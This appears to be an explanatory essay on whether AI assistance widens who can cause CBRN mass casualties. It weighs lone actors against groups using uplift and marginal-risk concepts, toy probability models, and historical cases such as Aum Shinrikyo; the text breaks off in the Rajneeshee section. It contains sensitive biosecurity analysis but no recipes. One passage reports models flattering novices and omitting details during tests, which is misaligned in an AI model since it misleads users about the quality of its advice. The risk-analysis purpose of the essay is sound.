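# How AI assistance could change who is able to cause mass casualties

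## Lone actors, groups, skill and intent

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people. Such attacks are rare, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which could kill on the largest scale, are rarer still. Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and most who do have lacked the training, patience, money or helpers that a CBRN weapon demands. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could change part of that, because they explain technical subjects in plain words, draw scattered sources together and help users work out why an experiment failed. If AI makes expertise easier to get in this way, who becomes dangerous who was not dangerous before?

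Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both. He reasons that a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner can commit a school shooting but not much more. He fears that AI will give the loner a virologist's ability. Others worry more about people who already have most of the necessary ability. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news article of February 2026, were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

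People discussing this subject often use the phrase "lone wolf", which conflates four separate things: whether attackers act alone, are trained, are disciplined, and have money.

### What "lone wolf" runs together

A lone actor is one person, or in some sources a handful, acting without direction from an organisation or a state. An organised group, such as a sect or a terrorist organisation, has members, roles, money and some command structure. Researchers disagree about how many people can count as a lone actor. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows up to five. *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) allows direct help from one or two others. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2019) includes only single attackers, because two people who plan together already pressure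 and lead each other as a group does. Righetti's definition would include five biologists with doctorates working together, which is far from the lone actor Amodei has in mind.

Analysts agree more about whether a lone actor can be under someone else's direction. According to an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, most terrorism analysts define a lone actor by the absence of command and control. Borum and colleagues compare two men whom analysts have both classed as lone actors. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", chose his targets and built his bombs with no outside help. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit by himself in 2009, but he had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, other people had built his bomb, and he reportedly claimed on arrest that al-Qaeda had directed him. He already had from an organisation the kind of help that a chatbot might give someone working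 alone.

Some definitions also require a political or religious aim, which leaves out most school shooters. Counts of lone terrorists and mass attackers can therefore cover quite different people, even over the same years.

A novice lacks the advanced training and laboratory experience that an expert has in the field the weapon requires. Kaczynski, a mathematician, would have been a novice in virology. Part of the gap is factual knowledge, which a novice can look up or ask for. The rest is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people gain through practice and mentoring and that written instructions convey poorly. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes the muscle memory of laboratory work from unwritten adjustments that a practitioner could put into words and from the pooled know-how of people in different specialities. He expected AI assistants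 to help with the last two but do little for muscle memory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Experts may use it to move into a neighbouring field. Righetti estimates how many people worldwide at each skill level have enough money to try to engineer a virus: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. These figures are rough (his range for the doctorates is 40,000 to 400,000), but the groups differ so much in size that this hardly matters.

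The term "lone wolf" implies discipline, and the evidence is mostly against that. Schuurman and colleagues collected 125 cases, close to every known lone-actor extremist in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. Most of these people took few steps to keep their plans secret, or took them badly. About 58 per cent gave others signs of violent intent, often months or years ahead, and in just under a third of cases somebody else gave practical help. Many were alone because of poor social skills or mental illness, not as a tactic. Kaczynski and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, are the usual examples of lone wolves, but Schuurman and colleagues treat both as exceptions, deadly in part because they guarded their secrecy. A dataset of known cases will miss careful plotters who gave up unnoticed, so it probably understates discipline somewhat, but it would have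 to understate it a great deal for the typical lone actor to fit the term.

Money tends to travel with size and training. Righetti sorts possible biological attackers into five classes:

| Class | People and training | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs | $10,000–$1 million |
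| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, possibly with state ties | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team, probably with state ties | $100 million–$10 billion |

Righetti treats discipline separately from the classes, as perseverance, meaning how long a would-be attacker keeps working on a plan before giving up or choosing something easier. Attackers who spend more money do not consistently kill more people. By the inflation-adjusted estimates he cites, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, and its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000.

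Known attackers combine these qualities differently. Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom investigators suspected of posting anthrax letters in 2001, was an expert working alone. Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy, organised group with some trained scientists among its members. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties acting alone, with no particular expertise or resources, but the U.S. Secret Service (2025), which has studied such attackers since the 1990s, insists that they fit no single profile.

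### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have used. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group an AI system and the internet, giving a comparable group the internet alone, and assigning both the same task. If 5 in 100 novices succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed with AI as well, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. If experts go from 60 in 100 to 70, the uplift is again ten points, but their success rate rises by only a sixth.

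Whether percentage-point gains or multiples matter depends on the size of the group. By Righetti's headcounts, a gain of ten percentage points would mean about two million more people able to do the task among science and engineering graduates, and 15,000 more among laboratory biologists. Almost no one in either group would ever want to do it. Even so, these numbers are why some people worry about novices while accepting that any one novice is unlikely to succeed.

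The result of an uplift trial depends as much on the task as on the participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* distinguishes uplift in knowledge, such as writing a better plan, from "real uplift", where a person does something at the bench that they could not have done otherwise. A trial can find a lot of one kind and little of the other.

Marginal risk, which people often confuse with uplift, is the risk that a model adds beyond what the internet, books and existing models already allow. In its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, says a model raises marginal risk when it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. A new model can therefore show large uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk, if an equally capable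 model is already free to download. A small uplift can add real risk if it reaches the few people who were one step short of being able to cause mass casualties.

AI can also make things worse in two ways. It can bring more people up to a level of harm that experts have already reached, or it can raise the ceiling by increasing the harm that experts can do. Sandbrink argued that chatbots would mainly spread existing capabilities, while biological design tools would mainly raise the ceiling, because they need skilled users and could help those users make something new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these tools as models trained on biological data that can identify, categorise or design biological entities. Sandbrink expected the two kinds of tool to combine as chatbots helped less skilled people operate design tools, and the distinction has begun to blur. One researcher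 who spoke to Transformer expects that within a few years scientists will put biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialist software themselves.

The line between spreading known skills and raising the ceiling is blurred, but the distinction still matters because different people benefit. Spreading known skills helps people who lack them, while a higher ceiling helps those already near it, namely trained experts, well-funded groups and states. Righetti mostly models the spread of known skills, so he says his estimates are better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

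### Why guns and pathogens are different problems

Most mass attackers use a gun, a vehicle, a knife or a bomb. The U.S. Secret Service (2020) counted 34 attacks in American public spaces in 2019 in which at least three people were hurt or killed. There were 37 attackers, so nearly all of them acted alone, and they killed 108 people. Lack of expertise did not limit these attackers, because shooting into a crowd or driving at one takes very little knowledge. An AI tutor in chemistry or virology would not help with such an attack, though a chatbot may still help the attacker plan it or encourage them to carry it out. Bombs require an intermediate level of knowledge. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, had help from Terry Nichols in acquiring and building the explosives.

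The harm from a conventional attack is limited to people within the attacker's reach, and it usually stops when the attacker does. Poison gas and anthrax share the first limit, since neither passes from victim to victim. A contagious pathogen has neither limit and can go on killing after the person who released it is dead or in prison. This is why Sandbrink thinks the risks from biological agents may exceed those from chemical ones, and why Righetti can set his threshold for an epidemic at more than 10,000 deaths, a toll that would be implausible for a gunman.

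So far, the historical record does not bear out the fear about CBRN weapons. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. Breivik killed more people with a bomb and guns than the letters and the Tokyo subway attack did together. As far as Righetti's survey of the evidence shows, nobody has yet deliberately caused an epidemic of that size. But the fear is about what would happen if the skill barrier fell, and casualty figures from when it stood cannot settle that.

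Easier access to expertise does not help equally with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amodei quotes Bill Joy, who observed in 2000 that nuclear weapons had required both protected information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Advice from a chatbot does not provide those materials. Amodei argues that in biology, materials have become much easier to get and expertise is the larger part of the remaining barrier, so most of the evidence about AI and mass casualties concerns pathogens.

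### What turns on the answer

If the person who becomes dangerous is disturbed and disorganised, small obstacles may be enough to stop them. Amodei calls this the best objection to his view, because a process that takes months, even with AI guidance, may need more patience than most disturbed people have. Righetti assumes that, of would-be bioterrorists who put in a month of effort, about 32 per cent would still be working after three months, 16 per cent after six and 8 per cent after a year. These are educated guesses based on bomb plots, earlier biological cases and a survey of forecasters, roughly checked against studies of dieting and gym membership. If they are right, most novices would quit within a few months, so an AI system that only helps the very persistent would barely change the total. To make a large difference, it would have to help impatient people finish quickly.

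A refusal, a delay or a demand for identification could be enough to make such a person switch to a gun, which is easier. A patient group loses only a week, because it can give the problem to another member, pay somebody, or wait for the next model. Amodei cites the 11 September attackers as an example of how much time and effort ideologically motivated terrorists will spend.

Trained experts pose a different problem because they may pass the checks on who can use a model's riskier abilities. These checks require credentials and a legitimate purpose, and Ivins, a biodefence researcher, would have had both.

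## Arguments about whether AI helps individuals or groups more

The idea that technology will let one person kill many people predates AI chatbots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired essay, Bill Joy (2000) noted that secrecy and scarce materials had kept twentieth-century nuclear weapons out of reach, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He thought the genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics of the twenty-first century would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was even more worried because engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves, which bombs cannot do.

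Joy, the chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had a personal reason to think about lone killers. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of his, and Joy felt that he could easily be the next target. He wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Later arguments that AI helps individuals more mostly elaborate on that remark. Kaczynski had the motive, intelligence and patience to cause mass casualties, but he lacked the knowledge of biology.

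More than 25 years later, no individual has killed on the scale Joy feared. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making mass destruction easier for individuals and small groups. Joy's argument is weakest in assuming that "knowledge alone" is enough. If a weapon also takes practical skill, money or helpers, as people who think AI mainly helps groups say, free knowledge doesn't put it within everyone's reach.

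### Ability and motive

Amodei takes Joy's essay seriously but finds it too pessimistic. He suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because people able to release a plague have a lot to lose. The training they need also contributes to the correlation, because few violent and unstable people get through years of steady work.

AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the biologist's skill. Amodei is thinking mainly of a chatbot that coaches a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helps when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps people who don't understand their computers. He is less concerned with one that recites facts, many of which are already public.

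There is evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to show that motive and ability go together. Amodei replies that anyone who succeeds at a hard attack must be skilled, regardless of who else wants to carry one out. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand has the skill for a certain attack, and that skilled people are ten times less likely than others to want to carry it out. Unskilled people with the motive would then outnumber skilled people with the motive by about 10,000 to one, yet every successful attacker would be skilled. If AI removed the need for skill, the unskilled people with the motive could succeed too.

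This reply only works for attacks that take skill. Stabbings and shootings take almost none, so if educated people are also over-represented among terrorists who use knives and guns, the difficulty of the attacks can't be the reason. Some educated people may be more drawn to political violence, and then the correlation that AI is supposed to break would be weaker than Amodei thinks.

Amodei also lists reasons why people who gained the ability might not use it, besides the patience needed for a project of several months. A plague could infect the person who released it. It doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and they couldn't aim it at the people they hate. He adds that murder seems to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, and he can find no new technology that explains the change.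 So new abilities don't lead straight to new attacks, but a fashion can change after one notorious case, and Amodei calls this kind of reluctance flimsy protection. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people could carry one out, but he fears what happens over several years with millions of people able to try.

### Many people, each very unlikely to attack

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this part of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) without relying on any particular technology. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have tried to keep the method secret, but other scientists would eventually have rediscovered it. Many cities would then have been destroyed by extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who just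 wanted to see what would happen.

Bostrom uses the term "the apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great personal sacrifice. He claims only that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of being one, so if enough people have the means, somebody with the means will also have the motive.

The arithmetic is simple. Let N be the number of people able to carry out an attack and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that one person does not attack is 1 − p. If people decide independently, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one attack is whatever remains:

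1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that 20,000 people have the ability to cause mass casualties and each has a 1 in 3 million chance of using it in a year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.7 per cent. Now suppose AI gives the ability to 10 million people who are each a tenth as likely to use it, at 1 in 30 million. The chance rises to about 28 per cent. Over ten years at the same rates, the chance would be about 6 per cent for the small population and 96 per cent for the large one.

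In this invented example, the average newcomer is less dangerous than the average expert, but the risk still rises about fortyfold because there are 500 times as many newcomers. They would have to be 500 times less likely than the experts to attack for the two populations to carry the same risk. The argument that AI helps individuals more therefore doesn't depend on Amodei's negative correlation between skill and motive. If he is right that unskilled people are more likely to have the motive, the gap is even wider.

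People don't decide independently whether to attack. Bostrom expects that after one attack of a new kind, everyone would know it was possible and more people would think of doing it. Suppose that in half of all years each of the 10 million people has a 1 in 15 million chance of attacking, and in the other half nobody is interested. The average chance is the same as before. The probability of at least one attack in a year drops from 28 to 24 per cent, but the probability of two or more rises from about 4 to 7 per cent. When many people become interested at the same time, attacks cluster, and a government might find them harder to deal with than the same number spread out.

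The historical record can put a rough ceiling on p for experts. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, which adds up to about 3 million person-years over 25 years. If none of these graduates has carried out a deadly biological attack, which fits the rarity that Transformer describes, their yearly rate is probably below one in a million. The invented rate of 1 in 3 million is below that ceiling, but so is a rate a thousand times lower. Many of these graduates also work on subjects that would not help them make a weapon, so the ceiling is higher for those who could make one. The record provides little evidence about the people who worry Amodei, since they have never had the ability. Risk modellers have tried to estimate those people's attempt rate from other kinds of violence.

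Bostrom's argument covers small groups as well as individuals, though it is often read as being only about individuals. He points out that a weapon can be dangerous because it is extremely easy to make or because a single use does extreme harm. He imagines a small nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world, although an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become a much greater threat. He then imagines that the same team could, in a year, make a biological agent able to kill billions from one release. Civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. If the work takes five people, a formula for the risk should count willing teams, and there are far fewer of those than willing people.

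Under this formula, lowering either N or p lowers the risk. Most proposals about AI try to keep N small by limiting who gains the ability. Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes lowering p by shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation.

### What groups have that a loner lacks

The argument that AI helps groups more starts from the claim that AI would add far fewer than 10 million people to those able to cause mass casualties. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make much of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. They argue that violence is difficult and that untrained people often fail at it because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. Advanced operations also need trust, money, coordination, secrecy and real-world experience.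 AI may make planning more efficient without replacing any of these.

Being able to divide up the work gives groups a larger advantage than it might seem. Suppose a plan requires five unrelated skills, and one person in ten is competent at each. Only one person in 100,000 is competent at all five, but a group of 20 people picked at random has about an even chance of including someone competent at each. Real groups also don't recruit at random. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had many scientists and engineers among its members. Money helps in a similar way, because a group can pay for skills it lacks and can afford to fail and start again.

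*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, holds that threat assessments overrate written knowledge. It holds that they underrate hands-on knowledge and the work of joining the stages of development and building a lasting organisation with its own people and equipment. If that is right, a loner whose AI system answered every textbook question correctly could still have most of the work left to do.

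A person working alone who depends on a chatbot also has trouble judging its advice. In the press article *Bio hazards*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who conducted oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, points out that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. An expert would recognise the bad advice and discard it.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan involves 30 decisions, that a chatbot gives good advice on 90 per cent of them, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the plan. A novice who can't spot mistakes has about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding. An expert who catches nine mistakes in ten has about a 74 per cent chance. If the chatbot improves until 99 per cent of its advice is good, the novice's chance rises to 74 per cent and the expert's to 97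 per cent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point is therefore very strong while models are fairly unreliable and gets weaker as they improve.

Transformer's reporting on tests at AI companies up to early 2026 is closer to the unreliable case. Experts who tried to get models to help them plan biological threats generally worked faster. Novices were more often confused, because the models flattered them, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement. The controlled trials of novices, which come later, give a more careful measure.

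The argument that AI helps groups more is weakest on motive. CSIS describes most terrorist groups as conservative. They prefer methods that already work because a failed operation can expose the network. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Most groups also have political goals and supporters whom an epidemic might kill. Byman and Subrahmanian think the bigger danger of biological mass killing comes from cults, nihilistic individuals and others who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to protect.

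So the groups best able to carry out such an attack mostly don't want to, and many of the people who would like to don't belong to a group. Amodei's negative correlation between ability and motive therefore applies to organisations too. Aum Shinrikyo is the main exception, since it had both scientists and the wish to kill on a large scale. For anyone who thinks groups matter most, the main concern is cults like Aum, states, and trained people inside legitimate institutions, rather than terrorist organisations in general.

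### Whether AI can stand in for a group

Those who think AI helps individuals more reply that it can supply much of what a group does, including planning and error-checking. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security News Wire, October 2026) discusses the worry that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, will make scientific planning, troubleshooting and coordination faster and cheaper. It also notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project, buying biological materials or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent. Planning and troubleshooting are much closer than physical work to what AI systems already do.

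Some evidence suggests that models can do more than repeat textbooks. In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, published a test of troubleshooting problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience. If he is right, some of what looks like hands-on knowledge is a large amount of ordinary knowledge that a chatbot can hold and pass on. But the test measured the quality of the answers, and to use a good answer a person still has to ask the right question and be able to carry out the advice.

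Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Breivik, who carried out complex chemical work alone to make an explosive. His case shows that one determined amateur can learn a difficult practical task from written material, but not how many others would fail, and Schuurman and colleagues single him out as unusually careful and secretive. Making an explosive is also different from working with living organisms, so his success is better evidence against the claim that novices can never do such work than for the claim that they usually could.

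Patience is harder to supply, because a chatbot can't make its user care about the project for longer. But it might shorten the project, which could have the same effect. On Righetti's estimates of how quickly would-be bioterrorists give up, cutting a plan from twelve months to three would leave four times as many people still working at the end. Better advice saves the weeks that people spend confused or repeating a mistake, but it can't speed up deliveries or other steps that take a fixed amount of time.

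AI might also let a loner get advice without the added risk of exposure that collaborators bring. Each extra member of a conspiracy is another person who may reveal the plan. If every member had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a year, a plot of 20 people would have a 64 per cent chance of exposure, against 5 per cent for one person. In practice, lone attackers leak their plans far more often than that, and the company that runs the chatbot may notice the questions. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't see the questions people ask their own copies.

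### Substitute for skill or multiplier of skill

These arguments imply different views of what AI does. If AI substitutes for skill, it lifts everybody to roughly the same level, so people with no skill gain a great deal and experts gain little. If it multiplies what people already have, experts gain the most, and people with almost no skill still have almost none.

Amodei mostly describes AI as a substitute for expertise, although he adds that experts may become able to cause even greater destruction. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks the most serious threat today comes from states and institutions with experienced scientists and secure laboratories. In a Guardian analysis that enikos.gr's *MI5* summarised in October 2026, she says that AI, by contrast, strengthens the expertise these groups already have and doesn't remove the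 need for it. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the New York Times that models like Claude have a relatively limited net effect on today's biological risk, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biological research.

Official warnings often don't specify whether AI would help individuals or groups more. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could increase the danger from existing biological weapons or make new ones easier to develop, including for non-state actors, according to Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026). A non-state actor could be a disturbed teenager or a sect with a laboratory and tens of millions of dollars, and a policy that would stop one might not stop the other.

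AI could substitute for expertise in some tasks and multiply it in others. Someone who wants a foreign document translated can rely on AI almost entirely instead of knowing the language. But someone who wants to know whether an odd experimental result matters may get little help from AI unless they can describe the result properly. The overall effect therefore depends on which tasks a plan involves.

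### A plan with five steps

Suppose an attack takes five steps and the attacker must succeed at every one. In this invented example, an individual without AI has a 0.3 chance at each step and a group has a 0.8 chance. Multiplying the chances for the five steps gives the individual a 0.24 per cent chance of completing the plan and the group a 33 per cent chance. If AI raises the individual's chance at each step to 0.6 and the group's to 0.9, the individual's chance of completing the plan rises to 7.8 per cent, 32 times what it was. The group's rises to 59 per cent, 1.8 times what it was.

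The group is still far more likely to succeed in any one attempt. But suppose individuals make 20 attempts for every group attempt. The table shows how many attacks would succeed out of 2,000 individual attempts and 100 group attempts, depending on how many of the five steps AI helps with.

| Steps AI helps with | Successful individuals (of 2,000) | Successful groups (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 33 |
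| 1 | 10 | 37 |
| 2 | 19 | 41 |
| 3 | 39 | 47 |
| 4 | 78 | 52 |
| 5 | 156 | 59 |

Each step that AI helps with doubles the number of successful attacks by individuals but increases those by groups by only an eighth. Groups still carry out more successful attacks if AI helps with three steps, but individuals carry out more if it helps with four. If AI helps with every step, individuals go from a small share of successful attacks to most of them.

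The result also depends on how often individuals try. Without AI, they would need to make 135 attempts for every group attempt to match the groups' total. With AI help on three steps they would need 24, and with help on all five they would need about 8. Someone who believes that almost no lone attackers would choose a weapon this difficult can accept the rest of the model and still think groups are the main danger.

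Even where groups remain the larger source, most of the added danger comes from individuals. With help on three steps, individuals account for 34 extra successful attacks and groups for 14. Which attackers pose the greater threat therefore depends on whether the question is about the total danger or about what AI has changed.

Part of this follows from the arithmetic and would happen with almost any numbers. A group that already succeeds a third of the time can at most triple its success rate, while an individual who succeeds once in 400 attempts could improve up to 400-fold. In this example, AI halves the group's failure rate at each step, from 0.2 to 0.1, and cuts the individual's by a little less than half, from 0.7 to 0.4, so the group is not getting worse help.

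The result changes if the plan is harder. Suppose that without AI a group has a 0.4 chance of completing each step and an individual only 0.05, and that AI raises these to 0.7 and 0.1. The individual's chance of completing the plan still rises 32-fold, but 2,000 attempts would produce an average of 0.02 successes. The group's chance rises 16-fold, to 17 per cent. The Guardian's analysis, as enikos.gr summarised it, describes a more distant risk that fits this pattern, in which highly specialised teams use AI to design entirely new pathogens or toxins. Experts may use AI mainly to attempt things they couldn't before, and a model of a fixed plan leaves out that gain.

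One very hard step can also outweigh all the others. In the original plan, AI might help with four steps while the fifth is practical work at which an individual has a 1 in 100 chance with or without AI. Individuals would still gain 16-fold, but their 2,000 attempts would produce fewer than three successes, against 52 for the groups. This is why the two sides argue so much about tacit knowledge. If there is such a step, the case for individuals mostly fails, however good AI's advice on the other four. If Götting is right that much of tacit knowledge is just a large amount of ordinary knowledge, there may be no such step.

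The model also assumes that everyone gets one try at each step, but real attackers can try again. An individual without AI who tries each step up to three times has about a 12 per cent chance of completing the original plan, compared with 7.8 per cent for someone who has AI but gives up at the first failure. With both AI and three tries, the chance is 72 per cent. In this model, AI would therefore help persistent individuals most, and a few of the lone attackers on record were persistent.

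Finally, every success counts equally in the table. If a successful group kills ten times as many people as a successful individual, groups stay ahead even when AI helps with all five steps. That assumption seems fair for conventional weapons, since more people can carry more weapons. It fits less well for a contagious disease, where the death toll depends more on how the disease spreads than on how many people released it. Amodei makes a similar point when he explains why he worries about small actors causing destruction and large ones seizing power. An actor must overcome everyone else to seize power, but someone with very little power can cause great destruction if it is much harder to defend against than to cause.

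Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which steps AI helps with. Uri Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), argues that capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, and reports that people who work to prevent extremism see AI closing the gap. Another GNET article argues that generative AI changes the early stage, when people gather knowledge and frame a plan, but leaves the physical constraints in place. On that account, AI helps with perhaps two or three of the five steps, and groups stay ahead, although the individuals' share grows. AI agents that can manage a project from start to finish might help with a fourth.

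Past attacks offer little evidence about which steps stopped people, because there have been few of them. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

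## Past attempts to build mass-casualty weapons

Past attacks are few, but researchers know enough about some of them to ask whether the people involved lacked information, hands-on knowledge, materials, organisation, good judgement, or the will to kill on a large scale. Any claim that AI advice could have made up for what they lacked is conjecture, because none of them had a capable chatbot. The six cases below range from a sect with thousands of members to a man living alone in a cabin.

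| Case | People and training | Money | Time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | A sect of about 10,000; a small circle of leaders, including a virologist and a doctor, did the key work | Millions of dollars | 1990–1995 | 22 in two nerve-gas attacks |
| Rajneeshees, Oregon | A commune of several thousand; a nurse ran the laboratory work | Little beyond the commune's normal costs | Months in 1984 | None, but 751 people fell ill |
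| Anthrax letters, United States | If investigators are right, one government scientist with more than 20 years' experience | Almost none of his own | A few weeks in 2001 | 5 |
| Ted Kaczynski, United States | One former mathematics professor who taught himself to make bombs | Very little | 1978–1995 | 3 |
| Al-Qaeda's biological work, Afghanistan | A few leaders and two trained biologists | Reportedly a few thousand dollars to start | About 1999–2001 | None |
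| Islamic State's chemical work, Iraq and Syria | Scientists and engineers, some from the former Iraqi state | Unknown, but the group had large revenues | About 2014–2017 | Few |

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world would soon end, and later that his followers should bring the end about. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, reconstructs the sect's weapons work from insiders' accounts. The sect had about two dozen properties in Japan and offices in three other countries (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Its leaders killed a disillusioned member, a lawyer, and the lawyer's wife and baby son before they tried to kill strangers in large numbers.

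Between 1990 and 1993 the sect tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. It released large amounts of material around Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. The toxin did not sicken the mice it was tested on or members who accidentally exposed themselves, but the leaders went ahead anyway. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, he argues, it would probably have struggled to grow it, infected its own members, and failed to spread it well enough to make many other people ill.

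The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, so he was an expert in a related field but had little practice growing bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thought this lack of practice mattered a great deal. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when CNAS released the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). By contrast, he said, someone with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

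Aum's structure also hindered its weapons programmes. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, according to the CNAS study's main observations, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). This helped keep the programmes secret but shut out people with skills they needed. Some of the leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. They were easily distracted, and also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines. After repeated failures, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

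The chemical work was eventually much more successful. In March 1994 the sect tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin, a nerve agent, but contaminated its own attackers, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Three months later it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were hearing a lawsuit against it. The wind shifted and the judges survived, according to Fox News' *Study*, but eight people in a nearby building died. The sect's attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 injured thousands.

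The Tokyo attack could have been much worse. Danzig and colleagues judged the sect's chemical programme more capable than the attack suggested. The main production plant was out of use after an accident, and the leaders acted in a hurry because they expected police raids. Police had unintentionally disrupted the programme in 1990, when they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and the sect, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. The police investigation was otherwise remarkably lax, and Japanese law at the time didn't specifically ban making poison gas.

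Aum had money and will, but its biological work lacked hands-on knowledge, the right material, openness to outside skills, and judgement. A capable AI system might have helped the virologist work in a field next to his own without the sect having to trust another person who could betray it. But the leaders ignored plain evidence that their product didn't work, so they might have ignored a chatbot too, or asked it only for encouragement. Fixing one problem would also have left them facing the next. AI advice would probably have made the biological work less inept, but it is much harder to guess whether the work would have become deadly.

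### The Rajneeshees and the anthrax letters

The Rajneeshees, an Indian guru's followers who had built a commune in rural Oregon, managed to carry out a biological attack with much less expertise than Aum had. In September 1984 they contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, making 751 people ill and putting 45 in hospital. The commune had its own medical laboratory, and the nurse who ran its medical corporation oversaw the work.

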